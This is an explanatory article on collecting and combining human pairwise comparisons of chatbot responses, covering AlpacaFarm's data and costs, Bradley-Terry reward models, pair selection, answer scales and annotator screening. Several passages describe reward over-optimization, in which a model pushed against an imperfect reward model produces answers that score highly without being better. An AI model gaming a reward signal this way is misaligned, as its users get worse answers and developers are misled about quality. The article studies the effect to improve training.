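# Pairwise preference annotation and cross-annotation: collecting, repeating and combining human comparisons of AI outputs

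## Preference datasets and what AlpacaFarm collected

In pairwise preference annotation, a person (the annotator) reads a prompt and two AI responses to it, and chooses the better response. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect thousands of these choices. They use them to train a model to produce more of what people chose, and to evaluate systems by counting how often people choose one system's responses over another's. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, collects choices for evaluation. It gathered about 53,000 votes on 22 models in its first three months, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023).

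AlpacaFarm, a testbed for methods that train language models on comparisons, covers both uses on a small budget. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Toronto released it in 2023. They paid crowdworkers several thousand dollars for votes and published the prices, so an outsider can work out what the money bought.

### Why developers ask for comparisons

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. In a game, the score is often enough. But nobody knows how to write a formula for "a helpful answer", and a system trained on a rough one can find ways to score well without being helpful. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this problem as the main reason for using human judgment.

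A system can also learn by copying human demonstrations, but this requires good demonstrators, and the system struggles to outperform them. Comparing outputs takes much less skill, so someone who could not write a good explanation of the Great Depression may still be able to tell which of two explanations is better. Kaufmann and colleagues trace learning from comparisons to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011 as a way to use qualitative choices instead of numerical rewards.

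*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual three-step recipe for language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and train a second model to predict them, and finally optimize the first model against the second one's predictions. The September 2026 edition treats this recipe as one part of a longer process, in which developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where no annotator has to choose. Developers still use preferences for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

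### From votes to a reward model

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) represents each record as a prompt, two responses, and a binary label for the response the annotator preferred. One prompt with its two responses is a pair, and one annotator's choice is a vote. Many datasets use a shorter form, with a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. If two annotators disagree on a pair, a dataset in this form must either contain two contradictory records or drop one of them. Even a unanimous record is a judgment that people make under instructions and time pressure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rewards a confident tone in a wrong answer.

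To learn from votes, developers need an assumption about how quality produces choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1. For this difference of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so A should receive about 73 of 100 votes on this pair. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 percent, since the formula uses only the difference, so a score has no meaning on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing such scores on pairs held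 back from training and checking what happens when developers use them.

A reward model is a neural network that produces these scores. Dubois and colleagues made theirs by further training their instruction-following model on the votes. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded votes more probable under the formula. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 (the negative logarithm of 0.73) for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B, so a surprising vote changes the scores more than an expected one.

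That matters for annotation, because the formula contains nothing about who voted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind it:

- preferences are transitive;
- a single score determines them;
- only the difference between scores counts;
- votes are independent across pairs, with no effects from individual annotators.

It adds that they often don't hold in practice. When an annotator has an unusual preference for bullet points, or is tired and clicks at random, the reward model can only treat the vote as evidence about the responses. Four votes on a pair would give some indication of how far apart the responses' scores are. A three-to-one split suggests a difference of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), though four votes are too few for a reliable estimate. From a single vote, the model learns only which response won, and it has to infer the size of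 the difference from similar pairs.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which Dubois and colleagues also tested, trains the language model directly on the votes. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes a reward model followed by reinforcement learning as the standard approach.

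### Using the reward model, and overusing it

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This leaves the language model unchanged, but each answer shown takes *n* times as much computation to generate. The main alternative in AlpacaFarm was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model so that its individual answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

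Dubois and colleagues judged the results by win rate, the share of prompts on which annotators prefer a system's output to that of a fixed reference system, in this case Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. A win rate of 50 percent means parity. In human evaluation, the starting model had a win rate of 44.3 percent. Using ten thousand human comparisons raised this to 50.7 percent with best-of-n over 1,024 candidates and 55.1 percent with PPO. Standard errors were just under two points.

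However, more optimization eventually stops helping. Best-of-n reached 51 percent with only 16 candidates, and raising the number to 1,024 brought no gain. As Dubois and colleagues pushed their models to higher reward scores, the human win rate rose for a while and then fell, a pattern called over-optimization. The reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, so a search for the answers it scores highest will also find answers that it scores too highly. A more intensive search finds more of these. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites an earlier finding by Leo Gao and colleagues that the gap between the reward model's score and true quality grows predictably with the strength of optimization.

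The same survey seems to overstate the case when it calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. The theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows quality that only rises or only falls. If quality rises and then falls, the turning point is a "hacking threshold" beyond which further optimization does harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case in which an imperfect reward model is harmless. If the model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them perfectly, and best-of-n works as it should. Errors do damage when they favour some answers over others.

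Votes are one source of such errors. Dubois and colleagues suspect that part of the over-optimization they saw came from annotators who disagreed with one another and with themselves, which made the reward model worse. If so, several votes per pair might have helped, but the team did not buy them for training, and the prices partly explain why.

### AlpacaFarm's three bodies of human data

AlpacaFarm started from Alpaca, an existing set of 52,000 instructions with example answers. Dubois and colleagues used 10,000 to train the base model to follow instructions, 10,000 to collect preferences, 20,000 without labels for methods such as PPO, and 2,000 for development, and kept the remaining 10,000 for future use. The base model was LLaMA 7B, a small open model from Meta. After the instruction training, it generated two answers to each of the 10,000 preference instructions, and crowdworkers who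 had passed a screening test chose between them to produce the training pairs.

For evaluation, the team assembled 805 other instructions from five public test sets. The largest share, 252, came from self-instruct, and the rest came from Open Assistant, Koala, Anthropic's helpfulness data and Vicuna. Each pair consisted of the evaluated system's answer and Davinci003's answer to the same instruction. Li, Zhang, Dubois and colleagues (2023) released 17,701 of these votes with *AlpacaEval*, a companion tool for automatic evaluation. The votes cover 22 models, which is almost exactly one vote per pair (22 × 805 = 17,710).

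The third dataset is much smaller. The team sampled about 650 pairs from the evaluation data, spread across models and test sets, and had four people judge each pair. The *AlpacaEval* documentation gives the total as 2,596 votes in one place and implies 648 pairs and 2,592 votes in another, a difference too small to matter.

The table compares the three, where N is the number of distinct pairs and K is the number of annotators per pair. The costs assume 30 cents a vote, based on the $300 per 1,000 human votes that Dubois and colleagues report.

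| Data | N | K | Votes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | $3,000 |
| Evaluation pairs, 22 models | about 17,700 | 1 | 17,701 | about $5,300 |
| Cross-annotated pairs | 648 | 4 | 2,592 | about $780 |

The costs in the first two rows agree with the team's own accounts. Dubois and colleagues report a one-time cost of $3,000 for the training pairs, which at 30 cents pays for 10,000 votes and no more. They put the cost of evaluating one model at $242, and 805 votes at 30 cents come to $241.50. (The instructions to crowdworkers promised 25 cents per pair. A platform commission of 20 percent would account for the other five cents.)

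Four votes on every training pair would have cost $12,000. For the original $3,000, the team could have collected four votes on 2,500 pairs, but it would have had to discard three quarters of its prompts. *AlpacaEval* reports a median of 36,800 seconds per 1,000 votes, or about 37 seconds each. At that rate, one vote on every training pair takes roughly 100 hours of work, and four votes take over 400. The team was already trying to avoid human costs of this size. In the published version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues gave the cost of an experiment as $3,150 with human feedback and $70 with AI annotators.

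Commercial budgets are far larger. LMSYS cited an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2, released in 2023. In the 2026 edition of his book, Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks and much of the early data discarded. He also reports that AI-generated preferences now perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that leading companies still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. The number of people who judge each pair therefore still matters to budgets, since using four annotators instead of one for the same number of pairs quadruples the cost.

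### What the four votes were for

Cross-annotation means collecting several independent votes on the same pair. AlpacaFarm cross-annotated 648 pairs to measure how often people agree and to get human majority votes for checking AI annotators. Each pair in the training data had only one person's vote. During collection, the team compared each annotator's choices with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and removed the votes of one annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time.

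The agreement measurements also come from cross-annotated pairs that compare a system with Davinci003, whereas each training pair contains two answers from the same model. Two answers from one model are probably more alike and harder to choose between, so agreement may well have been lower on the training pairs than on the 648 cross-annotated pairs. AlpacaFarm's data can't show whether it was, because each training pair received only one vote.

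Adjudication and review also involve more than one person per pair. In adjudication, a senior annotator or expert decides a disputed pair. In review, a second annotator sees the first one's choice and approves or changes it. Suppose four people would split three to one in favour of response A. Cross-annotation records that split. An adjudicator who sides with the minority records a win for B, and the final dataset may not show that most people preferred A. A reviewer who would have picked B without seeing the first choice may approve A because it looks reasonable, and two people then appear to agree. Both practices can improve a label when the adjudicator or reviewer knows more than the annotators, but neither produces independent votes. To measure how far its annotators agree, a project has to collect independent votes before adjudication or review.

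## Choosing the pairs and wording the question

A project first has to decide which responses to compare and what to ask annotators about them. Both decisions affect how often annotators agree, and therefore how much information a second or third vote on the same pair can add.

### Where the two responses come from

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the model almost always chooses the most likely word, and at 1.0 it uses the computed probabilities unchanged. Dubois and colleagues sampled both responses in each training pair from one model at temperature 1.0, which makes two answers to the same prompt differ more than they would at 0.7, the setting used to test most of their systems. Even so, some pairs differed only in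 punctuation or by a few characters.

An advantage of using a single model is that the reward model trains on the kind of text it will later score. OpenAI mixed its sources in a 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts, where annotators compared summaries from newer models, older models and people. The project's researchers agreed with one another about 65 percent of the time when both summaries were high-temperature samples from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80 percent of the time when a person had written one summary and an earlier model the other. Random choices would agree 50 percent of the time, so the margin over chance was about 15 points for the single-model pairs and 30 for the mixed pairs.

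High agreement doesn't make a pair useful for training, however. Suppose a reward model scores answers by a single feature, such as how many of the user's questions an answer covers, multiplied by a weight that it has to learn. If two answers differ by *d* on this feature, and an annotator picks the better one with probability *p*, the information that one vote gives about the weight is

$$I = p(1-p)\,d^2$$

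With a true weight of 1, a vote gives 0.0025 units of information when the two answers differ by 0.1. Information peaks at about 0.44, when the difference is 2.4 and the better answer gets 92 percent of votes. At a difference of 8, it falls back to 0.02. Near-identical pairs waste votes because we learn almost nothing from either outcome, and very unequal pairs do so because the outcome is almost certain in advance. Real reward models use many features, so two answers can differ a good deal and still be about equally good. Votes on such pairs can be even more informative.

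*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared random pairing with other schemes in a simulation. The simulation gave 100 items hidden values, generated noisy comparisons between them, and measured how closely each scheme's estimates tracked those values. One scheme was the Swiss tournament, borrowed from chess, which pairs items with similar running scores in each round. Another, Swiss InfoGain, pairs items for which *p*(1 − *p*) is highest, where *p* is the current estimate of the probability that one item beats the other.

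With a small budget of about 550 comparisons, only the Swiss tournaments beat random pairs analysed with the Bradley-Terry model. Swiss InfoGain stopped by itself after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. With budgets above about 15,000, the best scheme was to compare every item with every other and count wins. Random pairing caught up with that only at about 20,000. (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos also describe Swiss InfoGain as winning on the small budget, which is hard to square with the figure of 2,500. The plain Swiss tournament, at about 500 comparisons, is better evidence for small budgets.)

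A tournament needs many items that people can sensibly compare. AlpacaFarm had two answers to each of 10,000 instructions, and people can't sensibly compare an answer about the Great Depression with one about handwriting. Tournaments therefore suit projects that rank chatbots or have many responses to each prompt. The project also has to wait for each round of votes before preparing the next, whereas it can send out random pairs all at once.

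*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested ways of selecting pairs of language model responses. A model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which make 28 possible pairs, and the team had one of these labelled. Choosing the pair with the smallest predicted score difference produced a better model than choosing at random, and choosing the pair with the largest difference produced a worse one. In a second test, which selected pairs across prompts, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences to 15,000 others lowered the win rate. But the labels came from a reward model, which is as consistent on close pairs as on easy ones, while people are less consistent on close pairs.

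*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used human votes from OpenAI's summarization project. Some pairs had many votes; one split 11 to 11 and another 22 to 0. The study trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. The spread gave the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set gave clearly the worst. The high-agreement model's scores correlated with expert ratings of factual consistency much better than the spread model's did (a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35), but less well with ratings of relevance (0.51 against 0.74).

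The two studies are compatible, because a pair can be hard for a model and easy for people. A small predicted difference means that the model can't yet predict which response is better. Votes on that pair are worth paying for if people can tell which is better, but if people split evenly, a single vote is mostly noise. A project can find pairs with small predicted differences before it pays anyone, but it needs several votes on a pair to learn whether people disagree about it.

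### Ranking several responses at once

For InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI showed its annotators between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked them to rank them. A ranking of *m* responses contains *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. OpenAI had about 33,000 training prompts, which would give roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before it dropped the ties. Ranking also reduces the amount of reading, since an annotator reads nine responses to produce 36 pairs but would have to read 72 to judge the same pairs one at a time.

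These 36 comparisons depend on one another. If an annotator puts A above B and B above C, the ranking also puts A above C, even if the annotator never compared those two directly. Misreading one response also affects all eight pairs that include it.

When OpenAI shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new votes less well. A single pass is normally safe because the model trains on each example only once. But each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times.

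The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average their penalties:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{m(m-1)/2}\sum_{A \succ B}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The sum runs over every pair in which the annotator ranked A above B, and the fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice. All the pairs from a prompt now enter the same training step, and a prompt with 36 pairs has the same total weight as a prompt with 6. The model also processes each response only once. OpenAI reported much better accuracy on held-out comparisons.

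Ranking raises the number of pairs (N) without raising the number of people who judge each one (K). All 36 pairs come from one person, so that person's strong preference for bullet points, for example, can affect every pair. A project that reports a million pairs may therefore have far fewer independent judgments.

### Ties and degrees of preference

The simplest answer scale makes the annotator pick one response. If the two are equally good, the annotator has to guess, and the guess looks like any other win in the data. Offering a tie avoids this, but the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so developers often discard them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) removed the ties from two Nvidia preference datasets and lost 22 percent of the training comparisons in HelpSteer2 and 6 percent in HelpSteer3. Ties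 are less of a problem in evaluation, where each can count as half a win for each system.

AlpacaFarm gave annotators four options, with no tie: response 1 is better, response 1 is slightly better, response 2 is slightly better, or response 2 is better. Dubois and colleagues asked annotators to use the "slightly better" options as little as possible, but about 18 percent of votes still used them. Because the instruction discouraged these votes, the share of close calls was probably higher. For training, the team merged "slightly better" with "better", so slight and clear preferences counted equally, but they released the finer labels.

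In OpenAI's summarization project, annotators used a nine-point scale to record how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. People use such scales differently, so the team set a separate threshold for each annotator, above which that person's choices were expected to match the researchers' about 80 percent of the time. The team used only votes above these thresholds to choose among reward models. Low-confidence votes were less useful for training, but including them still improved the reward model.

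Preference strength can also help a reward model learn about pairs that nobody has compared. In an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), people strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, so B is probably better than C. Asking annotators for strength takes extra effort, so *ResponseRank* considers substitutes, including response time. Quick answers often indicate strong preferences, but some people are faster than others, and long texts slow everyone down. The method therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as votes by the same annotator. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Those tests used simulated response times, so real ones may help less.

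If ratings of preference strength are informative, a strong preference from some annotators should predict which response another will choose. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3, where annotators give both the direction of their preference and its strength from 1 to 3. They took pairs with at least three votes, withheld one vote, and kept only the cases where the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. They then averaged the strength of the remaining votes. The withheld vote agreed with the others 96.35 percent of the time when the average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases when it was higher.

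So strong preferences were more reproducible, but by less than four points, and only where the other annotators were already unanimous. Perfect agreement over almost 4,000 votes is surprising for judgments about text. Filtering could partly explain it. If someone had removed votes far from the rest before the data was released, strong preferences would rarely appear alongside an opposing vote. The result also doesn't establish that a 3 is three times as strong as a 1.

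Khorasani and colleagues then used strength in training, by requiring a larger gap between the two responses when the preference was stronger. On AlpacaEval, after an adjustment for answer length, their best method reached a win rate of 21.62 percent, against 16.39 percent for ordinary direct preference optimization. The method also changed how training handled length and uncertainty, so the gain can't all be attributed to strength. Still, recording strength adds only one distinction to each vote. A project can merge the categories later, but it can't recover strength if it collected only wins.

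### What counts as better

AlpacaFarm instructed annotators to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they preferred aesthetically. Its guideline gave none of these criteria priority and told annotators to decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference". Two careful annotators could follow it and still disagree, one choosing the accurate answer and the other the better-written one. The guideline mentioned repetition as a fault but not excessive length, and annotators tended to favour longer answers.

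The worked examples were more definite than the list of virtues. In one, the instruction was to paraphrase the question "What is the capital of France?" One response named Paris, and the other reworded the question. The reworded question was the right choice because the instruction was to paraphrase, not to answer. Examples like this settle cases that a list of virtues leaves open, but they can go out of date. The guideline's example of an inaccurate response was a claim that Donald Trump is the current US president, which was false in 2023 but became true in January 2025.

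OpenAI changed the order of priority it gave annotators partway through the InstructGPT project. While they produced training data, they were to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks, so OpenAI judged the finished system by different priorities from those used to train the reward model. Under the evaluation guideline, annotators could still prefer the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as a loan application. For borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

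Another approach is to ask about each quality separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the reason with the prompt "How to become a serial killer". An organized answer is more helpful in the narrow sense, but a refusal is safer. An annotator who must pick one winner has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and people will weigh them differently.

Dai and colleagues compared asking one overall question with asking separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed 61.65 percent of the time on the overall question, 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90 percent of it with separate questions and less than 80 percent with the single question. Many of the prompts concerned safety, where being helpful and being safe often conflict, so the gain from separate questions would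 probably be smaller for recipes or travel plans.

When annotators judge helpfulness and harm in separate questions, someone else has to decide how to trade one off against the other. Dai and colleagues did this in training. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then optimized for helpfulness while holding average harm below a limit. Training is arguably a better place for the decision, since the developers can see it and change it. But higher agreement on the two separate questions doesn't mean that annotators would agree on which response is better overall.

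### Rating responses one at a time

A project could have annotators score each response, say from 1 to 7, instead of comparing pairs, and then treat the response with the higher score as the winner. Scoring takes fewer judgments when a prompt has many responses. With five responses, an annotator gives five scores, while comparing every pair takes ten votes.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and direct choices for the same responses. In 500 human comparisons, the preference they inferred from the scores differed from the direct choice 58 percent of the time. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the annotator, the figure was 59.4 percent.

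The 58 percent figure is far above the rate at which scores and comparisons pick opposite winners. Annotators could also call a pair equal, and any case with "equal" on one side and a winner on the other counted as a mismatch. Scores easily produce ties, since around 80 percent of responses received more than 4 out of 7, and human annotators gave many of them a perfect 7. Two responses with a 7 each are equal by score, even if anyone who saw them together would pick one. Ordinary disagreement between annotators also contributes. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's direct choices with the majority of three others, the two matched only 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal".

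Some of the difference seems to come from the format, since an error is easier to notice next to an answer that doesn't contain it. Bansal and colleagues found that annotators sometimes gave higher scores to responses packed with more information, but chose the more accurate response when they saw the two together.

The format also affected which training method looked better. The team used best-of-n sampling with two reward models, one trained on the AI annotator's comparisons and the other on its scores. When people evaluated the results by direct comparison, the comparison-trained version led the original model by 11.2 points and the score-trained version by 5.3. When people evaluated by scores, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively. A one-point difference is too small to show that scoring favours score-trained models, but the advantage of comparison training disappeared. Reports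 of win rates should therefore say how annotators gave their judgments.

### Order on the screen

Some annotators lean towards whichever response they read first. Suppose two systems are equally good, but one vote in ten goes to the left-hand response regardless of its content. If the new system is always on the left, it gets those 10 percent plus half of the remaining 90, which makes 55 percent. This bias alone would give it about the same win rate as AlpacaFarm's best model trained on human votes (55.1 percent), even though it is no better than the other system.

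Randomizing the order of the responses brings the expected win rate back to 50 percent, but it doesn't remove position bias from individual votes. In cross-annotation, if all four annotators of a pair see A on the left, the same bias may lead the majority to choose A. A project can instead show A on the left to two of them and on the right to the other two. It should also store the order with each vote. Over 2,592 votes, the left side should then win about half the time, give or take two percentage points. A larger imbalance would reveal a position bias.

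Dubois and colleagues randomized the order of the two outputs for their AI annotators, which often preferred the first one. Bansal and colleagues had their AI annotator judge every pair in both orders, and recorded a tie if its choice flipped. A person who judged the same pair twice would probably remember their first choice, so random order is more practical for human annotators.

A screen that follows from all this could be quite short:

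> **Request:** I spilled red wine on a cotton shirt and only have kitchen supplies. How do I get it out?
>
> *Response 1 and Response 2 appear side by side in random order, with the same formatting and no model names.*
>
> **Which response would help this person more?** Correct advice matters most, then whether it fits the request. Don't reward length for its own sake.
>
> Response 1 is better · Response 1 is slightly better · Response 2 is slightly better · Response 2 is better
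>
> **Which response is safer to follow?**
>
> Response 1 · Response 2 · No difference
>
> **Tick any that apply:** The responses are nearly identical · I don't know enough to judge · The request is unclear

The first question requires each annotator to favor one output and records how strong the preference is. The tick boxes identify votes that are close to guesses, so the developers can decide later whether to use them. OpenAI's summarization team had a sensible procedure for the wording. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for the larger group.

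## Recruiting, screening and monitoring annotators

Annotators differ in how carefully they follow guidelines, so projects test applicants before hiring them and keep checking their work afterwards. The usual measure is how often a person's choices match someone else's. This catches people who click at random, but it also penalizes careful annotators with unusual preferences.

### AlpacaFarm's entry test and pay

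Dubois and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a fee. The paper's five student authors judged a shared set of pairs and made an entry test from 25 on which most of them agreed. (The number given in the instructions to workers is 24.) From an initial pool of 34 workers, the team kept the 16 who matched the authors' choices more than 70 percent of the time.

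To pass, a worker had to match the authors on at least 18 of the 25 pairs. Someone clicking at random would pass about 2 percent of the time, so the test was good at excluding guessers, but it was less good at sorting everyone else. An applicant who would match the authors on 80 percent of such pairs in the long run has an 11 percent chance of failing, and one who would match them on 60 percent has a 15 percent chance of passing. With 100 pairs and the same 72 percent pass mark, both chances would fall below 2 percent. The team paid $6.50 per applicant, or about $220 for all 34. The longer test would have cost about $870, a large sum compared with the $3,000 spent on the training votes.

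Because the authors chose pairs they largely agreed on, the test probably contained few close calls. A good score therefore shows that someone can judge fairly clear cases, but is weaker evidence that they can judge difficult ones.

It is unclear how many people did the work. The team later dropped one of the 16 annotators, which leaves 15, but the paper's limitations section lists 13 crowdworkers. Perhaps two of those who passed never started, but that is a guess. Either way, each person contributed an average of roughly 700 of the 10,000 training votes, so one person's habits could affect a noticeable share of the data.

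The team aimed to pay $15 an hour and offered 25 cents a pair, expecting most pairs to take less than a minute. The median hourly rate was $21. A fee per pair rewards speed, and it has to rise as the texts get longer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset in which responses average about 1,700 characters and the preceding conversation about 2,600. Reading the conversation and both responses takes around four minutes, so 25 cents a pair would come to less than $4 an hour.

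### Training and checks during the work

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI put more effort into training their annotators. In an earlier OpenAI project, a model had learned to write summaries that annotators rated highly but researchers thought fairly poor, so the team worked closely with its annotators, whom it paid by the hour.

New annotators first judged a shared set of summaries for pay. On some of these, they saw the researchers' choice and reasons immediately after answering. The researchers kept people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, most pairs went to a single annotator, but 10 to 20 percent of each person's questions came from a pool that others also judged. The researchers used this pool to roughly measure the quality of each person's work, and showed annotators where they had disagreed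 with others. They also ran a chat room, held office hours and fired the lowest performers.

On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. These rates are about the same given the margins of error, so the annotators had learned to match the researchers' judgments about as well as the researchers matched one another's.

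Discussion can raise agreement much further. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 95 percent of the comparisons they had discussed, and on 65 to 80 percent of the others. Their annotators could also discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room. Discussion is useful for training, but a project that needs independent votes should allow it only for pairs that everyone involved has already judged.

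The shared pool reveals when one annotator departs from the others, but not when the whole group's standards change together, because the annotators still agree. To detect this kind of drift, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between summaries from a fixed, older model and summaries written by people in most batches. If the rate at which annotators chose the model's summaries changed, their standards had probably changed too. The rate stayed constant, apart from random variation.

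Such a check needs a fair number of comparisons. With 200 in each batch, the difference between two batches has a standard error of about five percentage points, so only a shift of about ten points or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Smaller shifts may show up as a trend over many batches.

### Choosing people by their writing

Anthropic selected annotators by the quality of their conversations rather than by agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had people hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. About 20 Mechanical Turk workers produced some 80 percent of the early data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and invited those with sophisticated and varied dialogues to continue. They assumed that people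 who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge responses well.

They also hired people through Upwork, a freelancing site where they could pay by the hour. They could more easily encourage very good conversations there, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and accounted for about 80 percent of it.

Bai and colleagues tried scoring annotators on agreement by having them review one another's conversations. They found that people who often raised difficult topics tended to score lower. It was harder to say which response was better as a conversation became more sophisticated. A strict agreement threshold would have removed some of the people whose conversations were most valuable.

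Annotators and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63 percent of the time, well below OpenAI's figure. The largest reward model trained on the annotators' votes agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. The comparison covered about 320 pairs, too few to show that the model was better, but the model apparently did no worse than the annotators. Training on many people's votes probably helped by averaging out some individual mistakes.

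Combining several annotators' judgments doesn't average out mistakes that most of them make. For example, annotators often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, although they had detailed instructions to be very suspicious of links. A writing sample can't show whether an annotator checks facts.

### Specialists and crowdworkers

More recent projects have stricter entry requirements for technical subjects. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science and mathematics, work experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in other languages. A more general group judged everyday requests. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Wang and colleagues required them to justify each choice in a sentence or two and encouraged them to check facts online.

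Wang and colleagues collected three to five votes on each of 40,476 pairs, or between 19 and 32 votes per person, not counting votes on pairs they discarded. If the work was spread at all evenly, few people cast enough votes for their reliability to be measured accurately. A project like this depends more on entry requirements and on comparing the votes within each pair. AlpacaFarm did almost the reverse, with about 15 people casting some 700 training votes each. That makes an unreliable annotator easy to spot, but it gives each person's taste much more influence.

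The specialists' effect on data quality is harder to judge. On an agreement score where 1 is perfect, science specialists reached 0.894, programmers 0.897 and the general group 0.896. But the groups judged different questions, and the scores cover only the votes left after filtering. Wang and colleagues kept the three closest votes on each pair and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

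This rule probably explains why Khorasani and colleagues never saw an opposing vote alongside a strong preference in HelpSteer3. Votes run from −3 to −1 for one response and from 1 to 3 for the other, so a vote of 2 is at least three points from any opposing vote, and the rule would have removed every such pair.

A better test is whether specialists' votes train better reward models. On the code questions in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, a model trained only on the programmers' votes scored 65.5 percent, compared with 63.1 percent for one trained on the general group's votes and 68.5 percent for one trained on the science group's. This is weak evidence about expertise, because the groups' data also contained different prompts. The code questions test only whether a solution is correct, but the programmers' guidelines also covered comments and coding style. Wang and colleagues suggest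 that this difference held the programmers' model back. If so, its score understates the benefit of hiring experts.

The company that supplies annotators may also affect how strong their stated preferences are. Scale AI supplied the three groups above, and their combined ratings clustered around "better". Another company, Translated, supplied the language specialists, whose ratings clustered around no preference. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, although the multilingual prompts may also have produced more similar responses. A project that uses preference strength in training should therefore record which company supplied each annotator.

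### Signs of careful reading

A vote doesn't show whether the annotator read both responses. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how people read while choosing. They blurred the text, so participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three hundred people recruited through Prolific, a site for finding research participants, judged 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's data, with three people per pair. Each participant earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

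Participants re-read text in 54 percent of cases, most often the response they eventually chose. Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two responses. Returning to the preferred response may be a final check, while going back and forth suggests that the person can't decide.

Annotators who disagreed read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. Reading speed is still a poor test of an individual's care, because a difficult pair may both slow people down and make them disagree. The difference is also only about 7 percent, too small to identify a careless person from a few pairs. Very fast answers are more informative. Someone who spends 20 seconds on four minutes' worth of text can't have read it all, so a minimum time should depend on the length of the pair.

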